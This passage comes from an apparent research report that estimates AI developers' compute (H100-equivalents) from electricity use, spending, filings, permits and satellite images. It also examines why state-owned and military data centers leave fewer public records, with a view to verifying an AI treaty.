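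Neither estimate is likely to include the chips Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud. Epoch AI thinks these chips could raise the total by up to about 25%. They belong in a count of the chips that run OpenAI's models, but not in a count of the chips OpenAI could use for training, since it can't reassign them.

### Anthropic and a rival's memo

The starting figure for Anthropic, 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, comes from OpenAI's memo to its investors. OpenAI had a reason to make its competitor look small, and it didn't have Anthropic's records. Epoch AI therefore allows a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

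Anthropic also uses a more varied set of chips. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 used about 52% of the power, at 754 H100-equivalents per MW, and that Nvidia chips and TPUs used the rest, at about 977 per MW. The average is roughly 865 per MW, which gives 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. An error in the assumed mix would change the estimate less than it would for OpenAI. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

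Reported spending fits the memo less well. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, but the memo puts its power at 74% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips could explain part of the difference, and so could a chip fleet that grew mostly late in the year.

Evidence from buildings and chip counts supports the memo. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips. At 871 watts each, a million would need 0.87 GW of IT power, before counting any Nvidia chips or TPUs. Anthropic's report came several months after the memo's date, so it can't confirm the 1.4 GW, but it makes a figure far below 1 GW hard to believe.

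Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is much better evidence of spending than a leaked figure, because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 160% of its 2025 revenue. With revenue of about $4.5 billion, that is about $7.2 billion, close to the reported $6.8 billion.

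Converting the newer spending figures into chips is harder because rental prices varied widely in 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the company's compute spending at $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. At $1.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, that would rent 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the whole quarter. But SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centers in Memphis, agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips for $920 million a month. If they are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, Google is paying about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. At that price, Anthropic's $5.6 billion would rent fewer than 600,000 H100-equivalents for the quarter.

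Anthropic's average price was probably in between, since it has older contracts with Amazon and Google as well as a newer one with SpaceX. The prospectus therefore confirms that Anthropic's computing grew quickly but doesn't give a better chip count than the memo did. The count for the end of 2025 is also going out of date. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates compute spending of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

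The filing also contains leads on power contracts. Global Data Center Hub found that some of Anthropic's power and data-center arrangements last 20 years, that some planned sites will generate their own electricity from gas, and that Anthropic guaranteed a data-center landlord's power purchase contract for up to $500 million. The landlord is the buyer in that contract, so a search for PPAs under Anthropic's name could miss it.

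### How the evidence affects the range

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. The last column shows the upper bound of each interval divided by the lower bound.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figure | 1.7 |
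| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Chip sales and a guess at its share of Google's chips | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's power figure | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Chip sales and a guess at its share of Meta's chips | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company chip counts and satellite images of two sites | 1.3 |

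SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because nearly all its chips were in two data centers whose chip counts the company had disclosed. The ranges for the laboratories inside Google and Meta are wide mainly because outsiders can't see how the parent companies divide their chips. Even an exact total for Google's electricity use wouldn't reveal that division, because a chip draws power in the same way whether it trains a DeepMind model or ranks advertisements.

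### Active and contracted power

Cloud companies' filings and investor presentations often distinguish between active and contracted power. Active power is the capacity of data centers already running, while contracted power also includes capacity that the company has secured but can't use yet. Only active power can be converted into an estimate of existing chips.

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, makes a good test case because its prospectus disclosed both its power and its number of chips. Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave had 70 MW and 53,000 chips at the end of 2023, and 360 MW and 250,000 chips a year later. CoreWeave thus added 290 MW and 197,000 chips, nearly all of them H100s or the similar H200s, which works out to 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch AI separately calculated 1,454 watts per chip from server ratings, about 1% less.

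The match also supports reading CoreWeave's megawatts as IT power. If they included cooling at a PUE of 1.2, each chip would have only 1,227 watts of IT power, which is less than the server alone is rated to draw per chip.

SpaceX's filings suggest the opposite. The company reported about 1.0 GW of computing capacity at its two Colossus sites at the end of March 2026. Epoch AI's chip counts for that spring are 200,000 Hoppers and 250,000 Blackwells, which would need about 0.83 GW at its estimate of watts per chip. SpaceX's figure is about 20% higher. Cooling might add that much at an efficient site, so SpaceX may be counting whole-building power, or it may have had room for more chips. Either way, an analyst can't assume that every company means the same thing by a gigawatt of computing, and Epoch AI's 90% confidence in OpenAI's case looks a little high.

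CoreWeave stopped giving chip counts in 2025 but continued to report power each quarter: 420 MW, 470 MW, 590 MW and then 850 MW. More than half of the year's growth came in the last three months. With these quarterly figures, we can measure an error that we couldn't detect from annual electricity totals. CoreWeave's capacity averaged about 520 MW over the year. Applying the correction for steady growth to that average would give about 780 MW at the end of December, 8% below the reported figure.

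Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave's 850 MW ran about 781,000 H100-equivalents, and checks this against OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. In March 2026, Abilene had about 510,000 H100-equivalents and 590 MW of IT capacity, or 864 per MW. At that ratio, CoreWeave would have had 734,000. This match only partly supports the estimate, because Abilene uses Blackwell chips, which should provide about 1,200 H100-equivalents per MW, while about half of CoreWeave's chips were older Hoppers. Abilene most likely had more capacity than its installed chips needed. Multiplying such a site's capacity by 1,200 would overestimate its computing power by 40%.

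Contracted figures are much larger than operating capacity. OpenAI committed in January 2025 to securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). That is more than five times the 1.9 GW it had at the end of 2025. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon covers up to 5 GW, but the companies expected only about 1 GW of Trainium capacity to be available by the end of 2026. CoreWeave expects to finish 2026 with 1.7 GW running, which would double its fleet in a year. That forecast is better evidence of near-term growth than a contracted total, because investors can compare it with the result within months.

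Even a contract fulfilled on time is hard to convert into H100-equivalents, because most of the chips for 2029 don't exist yet.

### Counting the same gigawatt twice

OpenAI rents its 1.9 GW of capacity, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so adding its figure to theirs counts the same chips twice.

More than two companies can report the same chips. Microsoft rents some computing capacity from CoreWeave and similar firms and rents it out again. Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's filings that 72% of the firm's 2025 revenue came from Microsoft. If CoreWeave put 100 MW of chips in a leased building and rented them to Microsoft, which used them to serve OpenAI, then the landlord, CoreWeave, Microsoft and OpenAI could each truthfully announce 100 MW. An analyst who added up these announcements without checking for overlap would record 400 MW.

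Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adding the 2.9 million that OpenAI and Anthropic use would count them twice and overstate the world total by about 15%. The error can be much larger for a single company, since other companies own almost all the computing power OpenAI uses.

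The easiest way to avoid double counting is to count only one kind of company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company, while Epoch AI's figures for users assign the same chips to the AI developer. Electricity totals usually assign power use to the company that runs the machines. Each approach gives a usable total, but a figure from one can't replace a missing figure in another.

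The largest companies now rent chips to one another, which makes it harder to tell how many each one uses. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX. SpaceX owned around 1.4 million H100-equivalents by the middle of the year, so its own AI laboratory could use no more than about 1.1 million. Google's agreement to rent from SpaceX began in October, while Google was also renting TPUs to Anthropic.

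Dollar commitments overlap in the same way. Global Data Center Hub warns that the measures in Anthropic's prospectus can't simply be added together, which is why published totals for its future spending differ.

### Reconciling Google's chips with its electricity

Google is a useful test of the method because outsiders can estimate how many AI chips it has without using its electricity figures. Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, and from Google's share of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia discloses that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' reports to estimate Google's share at about 9% in 2025.

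By this method, Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, made up of 3.7 million in TPUs and 1.2 million in Nvidia chips. At roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents per MW, these chips would need 5.0 GW of IT power.

Google's data centers averaged 4.8 GW in 2025, including cooling. The 5.0 GW for the chips is based on the year-end fleet, so it should be compared with the load at the end of December, which had grown to about 5.6 GW. A little over 5.1 GW of that was IT power. Running the chips would leave only 0.1 GW, which is too little for Search, YouTube, Gmail, storage and every cloud customer who doesn't use AI chips.

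Much of the discrepancy is probably due to chips that weren't running yet. Chip companies record a sale when they deliver the hardware, sometimes to a firm that still has to build the servers. In its latest model, Epoch AI assumes that 69% of Google's chips were operating, or 3.42 million H100-equivalents (interval 2.62 to 4.55 million), which lowers the power they need to 3.4 GW. In its May 2026 article, Epoch AI used a simpler one-quarter delay and estimated about 4 million.

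The evidence for the delay is thin. Epoch AI relies mainly on CoreWeave, which took about three months to install its chips in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. If Google was as fast, more than 69% of its chips were running.

Parshall estimates that working servers draw 80% of their rated power. At that rate, 3.42 million H100-equivalents would use only about 2.7 GW. The estimate for TPUs is somewhat less certain because Epoch AI took its allowance for the power used by the rest of the server from Nvidia's GB200 system.

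Chips in other companies' buildings explain very little of the gap. For leased sites, Google's total leaves out only about 0.2 GW of overhead. It would also leave out any Google chips that another company operated, but there is no sign that there were many of these in 2025. Under the SpaceX deal, by contrast, Google will use chips that it doesn't own and whose electricity it probably won't report.

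| Assumption about Google's AI chips, end of 2025 | IT power they use | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| All 4.98 million running at rated power | 5.0 GW | 0.1 GW |
| 3.42 million running at rated power | 3.4 GW | 1.7 GW |
| 3.42 million running at 80% of rated power | 2.7 GW | 2.4 GW |

The last row leaves 2.4 GW for ordinary computing at the end of 2025, which is plausible. In 2022, before most of these chips existed, Google's data centers averaged just under 2.4 GW, or about 2.2 GW of IT power, so ordinary computing would have grown only slightly since then.

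Growth during 2025 is a tougher test. Epoch AI estimates that Google's operating chips rose from 0.96 to 3.42 million H100-equivalents over the year. At 1,000 H100-equivalents per MW and 80% of rated power, the added chips would need 2.0 GW, but the IT power of all Google's data centers rose by only about 1.4 GW.

Older chips could explain most of the discrepancy. If the chips running at the start of the year provided only 700 H100-equivalents per MW, about the same as an H100, they were already using 1.1 GW. The increase would then be 1.6 GW, which is close to 1.4 GW given the errors in both numbers. Google may also have grown faster late in the year than the steady-growth correction assumes. Still, the comparison suggests the number of chips running was more likely below 3.42 million than above it.

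### The errors from megawatt-hours to chips

An analyst without data on Google's chip purchases could estimate its AI computing capacity from its electricity use. Subtracting 2.2 GW for ordinary computing from the 5.1 GW of IT power at the end of 2025 leaves 2.9 GW for AI. If the AI chips drew 80% of their rated power, their total rating was 3.6 GW, which equals 3.6 million H100-equivalents at 1,000 H100-equivalents per MW. Epoch AI's figure, which comes mostly from chip sales, is 5% lower.

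Both estimates depend on assumptions about installation, power draw or ordinary computing that nobody outside Google can check, so they could easily have differed by much more. The table shows how much each step could change the 3.6 million figure if the other steps were right.

| Step | Value for Google | Plausible range | Effect on the chip estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual electricity to average load | 42 TWh | 42 to 42.6 TWh | 0 to +3% |
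| Average load to year-end load | 5.6 GW | 5.5 to 5.8 GW | −3% to +6% |
| Year-end load to IT power | PUE of 1.09, published | 1.14 to 1.25 if borrowed from other companies | None for Google; −8% to −22% with a borrowed value |
| IT power to AI power | Subtract 2.2 GW | Subtract 1.7 to 2.9 GW | −24% to +17% |
| Actual draw to rated power | 80% | 70% to 90% | −11% to +14% |
| Rated power to H100-equivalents | 1,000 per MW | 688 (all H100s) to 1,210 (all GB200s) | −31% to +21% |

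If the errors are independent, they combine to about −41% and +31%, which gives a range of 2.1 to 4.7 million. For a company like Microsoft, which reports a single total, subtracting office electricity use would add another few percent.

Knowing Google's exact mix of chips would narrow the range to about 2.6 to 4.4 million. Perfect meter readings for December 2025 would hardly change the range, because the two largest errors come from the type of chip and the amount of ordinary computing, which electricity meters don't measure.

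## Why state-owned and military operators leave few such records

Microsoft publishes its electricity use because investors and customers want to see it. Entergy filed hundreds of pages about Meta's Louisiana campus because it needed regulators to approve the gas plants. A government that owns its data centers can often do without investors, customers and public hearings. In that case, nobody has a reason to produce such records.

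### The demands behind each record

A private developer wants a PPA because it helps the developer borrow money to build a solar farm, and the buyer often signs and announces one to support a climate claim. If a state utility builds the farm from its own budget and supplies a ministry's data center at the ordinary tariff, the utility doesn't need a PPA to get a loan, and the ministry may have no climate claim to support. An analyst would then find no PPA, even though the data center would draw just as much power.

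| Record | Who wants it from a private operator | If the state owns the operator | If the state also owns the utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual electricity total | Investors, customers, stock exchanges | Often disappears, unless the operator has listed shares or bonds | No further change |
| Emissions inventory | The same groups | May go to a ministry instead of the public | No further change |
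| PPA | The plant's lenders; buyers with climate targets | A government target may replace the company's | The utility can supply the power without a separate contract |
| Utility contract and rate case | Regulators protecting other customers | Little change | Public funds can absorb the cost, so there may be no hearing |
| Securities filing | Shareholders and bondholders | Disappears, unless the operator has listed shares or bonds | The utility's reports to investors may disappear too |
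| Building and environmental permits | Neighbors and local officials | Usually remain, except at military sites | Usually remain |

Permits depend least on who owns the site. A gas turbine pollutes the nearby air whoever owns it, and a local government still has to know what is being built on its land.

When a state sells shares in its companies, borrows abroad or requires its agencies to publish, some of the missing records become available.

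### China's listed telecom companies

The Chinese state controls the country's three big telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, but other investors hold some of their shares. China Mobile's shares trade in Hong Kong, where the stock exchange requires companies to report on their energy use and emissions.

In its 2024 sustainability report, China Mobile (中国移动) puts its electricity use at 59.4 TWh, excluding electricity matched with the more than 3.5 TWh of renewable power it bought that year. Adding that back gives about 62.9 TWh, an average load of 7.2 GW. Google's data centers averaged 4.8 GW the following year.

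The comparison with Google is misleading because much of China Mobile's electricity runs its phone network. *China Telecom*, an undated profile by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, attributes 20% of China Telecom's electricity use to data centers. If China Mobile's share were the same, its data centers would have drawn an average of about 1.4 GW in 2024.

The next year's report allows an estimate that doesn't borrow another company's share. China Mobile reports that the PUE of its 55 large and extra-large data centers fell by 1.4% during 2025, to 1.285, and that this was equivalent to saving 120 million kilowatt-hours a year. An analyst can work back from the saving to the load:

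1. The PUE a year earlier was 1.285 ÷ 0.986, or about 1.303.
2. The improvement therefore saved about 0.018 kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt-hour of IT energy.
3. Saving 120 million kilowatt-hours at that rate takes about 6.6 TWh of IT energy.
4. Multiplying by 1.285 gives 8.5 TWh in total, an average load of about 1.0 GW.

Because the two published figures are rounded, the total could be anywhere from 7.8 to 9.1 TWh. If China Mobile meant that the PUE fell by 0.014, the total would be 11 TWh. The estimate also leaves out the company's smaller data centers, which may be why it is lower than the one based on China Telecom's share. Even so, both methods give a power draw of about 1 to 1.5 GW for China Mobile's data centers.

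China Mobile's scope 2 emissions are harder to compare from year to year because the 2025 figure is from before the company subtracted renewable purchases, while the 2024 figure must be from after. Dividing the 2024 figure of 32.26 million tonnes by that year's grid factor of 0.5366 tonnes per MWh gives 60.1 TWh, close to the company's total electricity use without renewables. Emissions seem to have risen by 8.6%, to 35.02 million tonnes in 2025, but adding back the 1.87 million tonnes that the company credits to its 2024 renewable purchases reduces the rise to 2.6%.

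The 2025 figure is more useful for estimating load. Dividing it by about 0.53 tonnes per MWh, the rate implied by the savings China Mobile claims for its renewable purchases, gives 66 TWh, or an average load of 7.5 GW for the whole company.

Renewable purchases are as poor a guide to load growth in China as they are elsewhere. Greater China's three largest operators bought 6.3 TWh of green electricity in 2024, five times as much as in 2023 (GSMA, *Mobile Net Zero 2025 Greater China*, 2025), but their load grew far less.

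Company reports also give little information about data-center load. China Mobile's 2024 report describes its Hohhot data center as the largest single AI computing center of any telecom operator in the world. It gives the site's PUE (1.163) and its share of renewable electricity (66%), but both are ratios, so they don't show how much power the site uses.

### What project approvals reveal

Chinese officials collect energy data on individual sites before they are built. Under rules from 内蒙古自治区 (2025), the government of Inner Mongolia, a company must first obtain an energy-saving review, in which officials examine the project's expected energy use, energy efficiency and carbon emissions. A developer that skips or fails the review may not build the project or operate anything it has already built.

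Reviews often state energy use in tonnes of standard coal, a common unit in Chinese planning. To convert that figure to electricity use, an analyst has to know which convention the review used. Suppose a review lists 24,580 tonnes a year for a data center that uses only electricity. If officials counted the energy in the electricity itself, at 0.1229 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the site would use 200 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 23 MW. If they counted the coal a power plant would burn to generate that electricity, at about 0.3 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the average would be 9 MW.

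Shanghai has published power figures directly. In a notice on energy quotas, the city's economy and information technology commission, 上海市经济信息化委 (2021), listed new data centers with their owners, addresses, rack counts and design power in megawatts. A later list from 上海市经济信息化委 (2023) includes a China Unicom data center in the Lingang district with 3,000 racks and 18 MW.

The 18 MW is the design power of the racks, so it is close to IT power. With a PUE of 1.3, the building would draw about 23 MW at full load. At the load factor of 0.82 that Li estimated for Alibaba's fleet, it would average 19 MW. If the racks held only H100s and their networking, 18 MW would be enough for about 12,400 H100s.

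Several other projects on the two lists also have exactly 3,000 racks and 18 MW. That suggests a standard allowance rather than an engineer's estimate for each building, so the figure is better evidence of what Shanghai would permit than of what China Unicom needed.

A rack count is much less useful for estimating load without a power figure. 内蒙古自治区人民政府办公厅's *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024), a policy from Inner Mongolia's government, directs new data centers of 3,000 or more "standard" racks to a cluster around Horinger. Chinese planners usually count a standard rack as 2.5 kW, which makes the threshold 7.5 MW. Shanghai's 3,000 racks were designed for 6 kW each. China Telecom has more than 500,000 racks, which could mean more than 1.25 GW at 2.5 kW per rack or more than 3 GW at 6 kW.

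The same policy sets a minimum of 80% renewable power for data centers and encourages wind and solar companies to sign multi-year contracts with AI computing centers. So these contracts exist in China, but they partly reflect government policy, and neither side has the same reasons as Google or Amazon to publicize them. But the policy makes a large data center's location easier to guess, because an operator that builds one elsewhere in the region loses government support.

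Environmental approvals can show the size of a site's grid connection. *关于中国移动长三角（无锡）马山数据中心服务器生产组装及通信工程项目110千伏变电站新建工程环境影响报告表的批复* (无锡市数据局, 2025), an approval from Wuxi's data bureau, covers a substation for a China Mobile data center. China Mobile had to get this approval even though the state controls it. The substation will have two transformers of 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) each, and the plan is to have four eventually. One MVA delivers about 0.95 MW to a typical data center, so the first two could carry 190 MW, or 95 MW if the company wants either one to be able to carry the whole load when the other fails. Four transformers with one in reserve could carry 285 MW.

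### What is hard to find in China

Some official records name data centers but leave out their energy use. Beijing's planning commission (北京市发展和改革委员会) published its spot checks of energy-saving reviews for late 2025, which list several data-center projects and their owners, including a China Unicom site. The list shows that inspectors found no violations, but it gives no megawatts or megawatt-hours.

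Disclosure also varies between cities. A December 2025 environmental report on a substation for an AI computing park in Ulanqab, 远景（乌兰察布）科技开发有限公司's *建设项目环境影响报告表* (2025), gives the site's coordinates to a fraction of an arcsecond. The public edition of a July 2026 report on a data-center substation in Datong, 山西中云智谷数据科技有限责任公司's *建设项目环境影响报告表* (2026), leaves the coordinates blank. Two reports from different companies in different provinces are weak evidence of a national trend. But access from abroad has clearly become harder. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Chinese data providers had restricted overseas users' access to company registrations and procurement documents.

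The government has better data. *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (工业和信息化部, 2024), the industry ministry's manual for inspecting data centers, has companies check themselves first and sets out how to count their energy use and calculate a measured PUE. An inspector who followed it would have much of the data an outside analyst wants.

China's grid companies may know less than the ministries, since Wang and colleagues found that grid companies often become involved only after officials have approved a project. The most informative file on a data center's future load is more likely to be the energy-saving review in China, whereas in Louisiana it is part of the utility's case before its regulator.

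Military projects may lack even that review, because national rules issued in 2023 let projects involving state secrets go ahead without a separate energy report.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, illustrates what an analyst can learn without the usual records. Huawei is not formally state-owned. Its employees hold its shares through a union committee, and the shares aren't publicly traded, so it faces less investor pressure than China Mobile does.

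In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's power mainly from satellite images of its cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so the number, type and size of the cooling units limit how much computing a building can support. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the north zone have far fewer cooling towers and probably don't hold AI chips. Cottier and Bye excluded that zone and counted four buildings with dense cooling, which could support 286 MW of IT power.

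They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image seems to show water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have colored "ghosts" because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. These signs show that the cooling was on, but not how hard the computers were working.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) assumes that only about 76% of the racks are in use, so its building-by-building estimates are lower than 286 MW.

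| Date | AI buildings running | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | 4 | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (forecast) | 5 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

The reported 76% occupancy rate is for the whole Horinger New Area, not for Huawei's buildings. Huawei's three running buildings would have about 224 MW of IT power and 107,000 H100-equivalents if every rack were filled, or 112 MW and 53,000 if half were.

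The rest of the estimate came from chip sales. Cottier and Bye assumed a four-month delay between sale and use, and concluded that the three buildings held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing capacity of an H100. The 90% interval for the site is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so its upper bound is 3.9 times its lower bound. The ratio was 1.7 when Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's whole fleet from a published power figure.

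Using an American ratio of computing to power would have given a much worse estimate. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, compared with 1,210 for Nvidia's GB200. An analyst who knew the 170 MW figure but assumed GB200s would overestimate the site's computing capacity by a factor of 2.5. The ratio may also change as the site grows. In Epoch AI's forecast, the fifth building raises IT power by 63% but computing capacity by only 36%.

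A few official records helped. According to Epoch AI, a local government announced that the fourth building at Horinger had completed its acceptance filing around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI took this to mean that the building was structurally complete, and allowed three more months for installing servers. For other sites, Epoch AI checks satellite images against permit documents and hardware specifications. The most valuable document for Horinger would be its energy-saving review, which would give the expected electricity use that Epoch AI had to infer from fans and cooling towers.

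Cottier and Bye think two Chinese sites might match or slightly exceed Horinger. One belongs to VNET, a privately owned company listed on Nasdaq, which tells its investors how many megawatts of data-center capacity it has in service. The contrast with Huawei and state-controlled China Mobile suggests that a stock-market listing matters more to disclosure than private ownership does.

### A state utility in Ajman

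In the United Arab Emirates, the state can have a stake in both a data center and its electricity supplier. The Federation of American Scientists used a data center in Ajman and xAI's Colossus as its two case studies in tracking sites by satellite. The Ajman data center's owner, Khazna, is part of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, whose investors include the state fund Mubadala. The federal government owns Etihad Water and Electricity, the utility that serves Ajman.

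Khazna still has to attract tenants, and it advertises 100 MW of capacity at the site. That could run about 69,000 H100s if it is all IT power, or about 49,000 if it covers the whole building and the peak PUE is 1.4. Tenants would know which kind of capacity it is, but an outsider can't look it up in a rate case. The utility has no private shareholders to inform, and the government doesn't need a public hearing to decide how to share the cost of new power plants.

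The United States requires a license to export advanced AI chips to the Emirates, so American officials can ask where the chips will go and who will use them. Those officials' files could be more informative than anything the utility publishes, but they aren't public either.

### The NSA's data center in Utah

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, built a data center at Camp Williams, a National Guard site near the city of Bluffdale. Congress paid for it through the public military construction budget, so its existence was never secret. Its running costs are harder to find because they are paid from the intelligence budget, for which the government publishes only totals. A 1959 law also lets the NSA withhold information about its activities.

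James Bamford reported in Wired in 2012 that the site would need 65 MW, at an estimated cost of $40 million a year. Running at 65 MW all year would take 569,400 MWh, so the estimate works out to about $70 per MWh. The cost estimate looks like the 65 MW multiplied by a plausible price, in which case it isn't independent evidence of the load.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2013 that the NSA's Utah data center used 65 MW continuously, at a cost of more than $1 million a month. Large customers in Utah paid around $60 per MWh at the time, so $1 million a month would buy an average of only 23 MW. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the bill was far higher. The same article described repeated electrical failures that had delayed the opening by a year. The 65 MW figure is therefore good evidence of the load the NSA meant the site to support, but not of what it drew in 2013.

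Utah's legislature nearly made a better estimate of the NSA site's load possible. In 2013 it allowed a state development authority to tax electricity at the site at up to 6%, and the NSA objected. Published receipts from such a tax would reveal the electricity bill. For example, receipts of $1.2 million in a year at the full rate would imply a bill of $20 million, or an average load of 38 MW at $60 per MWh.

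More information became public through water records, because the city of Bluffdale supplied the water and was subject to Utah's public-records law. The Salt Lake Tribune asked the city for the data center's monthly water use, and the city refused. In a letter supporting the refusal, an NSA official argued that anyone who knew the water use could work out the site's computing power. In 2014 a state committee ordered the city to release the figures.

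The NSA's argument was partly right. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a data center cooled entirely by evaporation needs about 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, or perhaps 2 including the water it flushes away to prevent mineral buildup. If such a site used 6 million gallons in July, its average load would be between 15 and 20 MW. But a data center of a very different size could use the same amount of water if it were cooled another way, as Microsoft's locations show.

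Early forecasts of the site's water needs were even less reliable. Press reports gave a figure of up to 1.7 million gallons a day, but actual use in the first years was much lower. At a steady load of 65 MW, the forecast works out to 4.1 liters per kilowatt-hour, about twice what evaporative cooling should need. It probably included room for expansion or described the most the city might have to deliver.

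Even a confirmed load wouldn't show how many AI chips the NSA had. If all 65 MW went to IT equipment, it could power about 45,000 H100s, but the agency designed the site around 2010, largely to store data.

### What military energy reports combine

US law requires the Defense Department to report to Congress each year on the energy its bases use. These reports are public and give totals for the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and other parts of the department. In recent years, its buildings and bases have used very roughly 25 to 30 TWh of electricity a year, an average load of around 3 GW.

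A data center drawing a constant 65 MW would account for about 2% of that total. The published totals also include barracks, hospitals, shipyards and airfields, so they might not rise if a new data center opened in the same year that the department closed a base or insulated its housing. The reports are meant to help Congress judge whether the department is saving energy and can keep its bases running during a blackout, and neither purpose requires a separate figure for computing. Federal law also lets agencies exclude buildings that use energy for national security from some efficiency targets. The European Union similarly exempts defence sites from its reporting rules.

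The totals also leave out computing that the military rents. In 2022 the department awarded cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The companies count the electricity for that work in their own totals. Microsoft's 4.2 GW therefore probably includes some military load, but neither Microsoft's records nor the department's show how much.

Contractors sometimes disclose information that the government withholds. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to invest up to $50 billion in computing for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 GW, some of it in data centers for secret and top-secret work. That is 20 times the reported size of the NSA's site in Utah. The announcement also covers civilian agencies and describes future capacity, so it is weak evidence of current military load. Amazon had a reason to publish it because investors want to know where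 the company is spending its money.

### Private data centers on military bases

In October 2025 the US Air Force invited companies to lease about 3,100 acres on five bases for AI data centers. A company that builds there would own the data center and could sell computing to ordinary customers. It would also need many of the people that a military operator does not need.

- Lenders would want to see a lease, tenants and a reliable supply of electricity.
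- The local utility would want a contract with minimum payments if it had to build new lines or power plants, and might need a regulator's approval.
- Investors would expect a publicly traded owner to disclose a project of this size.
- State officials would normally have to issue an air permit if the company installed gas turbines.

The Air Force also has to advertise the land, so a verifier can learn the location before construction begins. There may be no county planning hearing, because local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own land.

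How a data center on a military base gets its electricity affects how useful these records are. If the company buys directly from the utility, the contract and the meter cover only the data center. If it takes power through the base's network, the utility may see one combined load, and only the base would have a separate figure for the data center. A company that generated its own power would leave no utility record.

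A commercial data center on an air base may have no military tenants, so its location alone is weak evidence of military use. If the Air Force did rent half of it for classified work, the owner's electricity total would combine that half with the rest.

### State bodies that disclose more

Some state bodies publish more about their electricity use than private companies do. China Mobile gives enough information to calculate its total consumption, while Amazon publishes no total. xAI's grid supply in Memphis became public because the federally owned TVA needed its board to vote on it. Bluffdale had to give a newspaper the NSA's water records because it was a city. If a private water company had served the site, the newspaper would have had no comparable right to the records.

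Even Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which simulates nuclear weapons on its El Capitan supercomputer, has published the machine's power draw. The TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers gives it as about 29.6 MW during a speed test, so the average is probably lower. No hyperscaler publishes as much about a single AI cluster. The laboratory gains from the publicity because a place on the list impresses scientists and the politicians who fund the machine.

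These examples are a serious objection to treating state ownership as the cause of missing records. They fit better with the explanation that records depend on who can demand them, as shareholders, voters, city residents and legislators can. But operators that disclose for prestige do so only while it benefits them. In 2016 China's state supercomputing center in Wuxi took first place on the TOP500 list with a machine that drew 15.4 MW. After the United States restricted exports to Chinese supercomputing centers, publicity could bring sanctions as well as prestige. China has since built at least two much faster machines, according to Western researchers, but has not submitted either to the list.

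## What a treaty verifier can conclude from these records

Nuclear inspectors have long separated two questions that a verifier of an AI agreement would also face. Correctness is whether what a country declared is true, and completeness is whether it declared everything. If a country accurately reports the uranium at one plant but never mentions a second plant, its declaration is correct but incomplete. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and the IAEA (2013) describes verifying both as its right and its obligation. (Parshall uses "correctness" more narrowly. Here it also covers whether a declared data center is as large as its owner says.)

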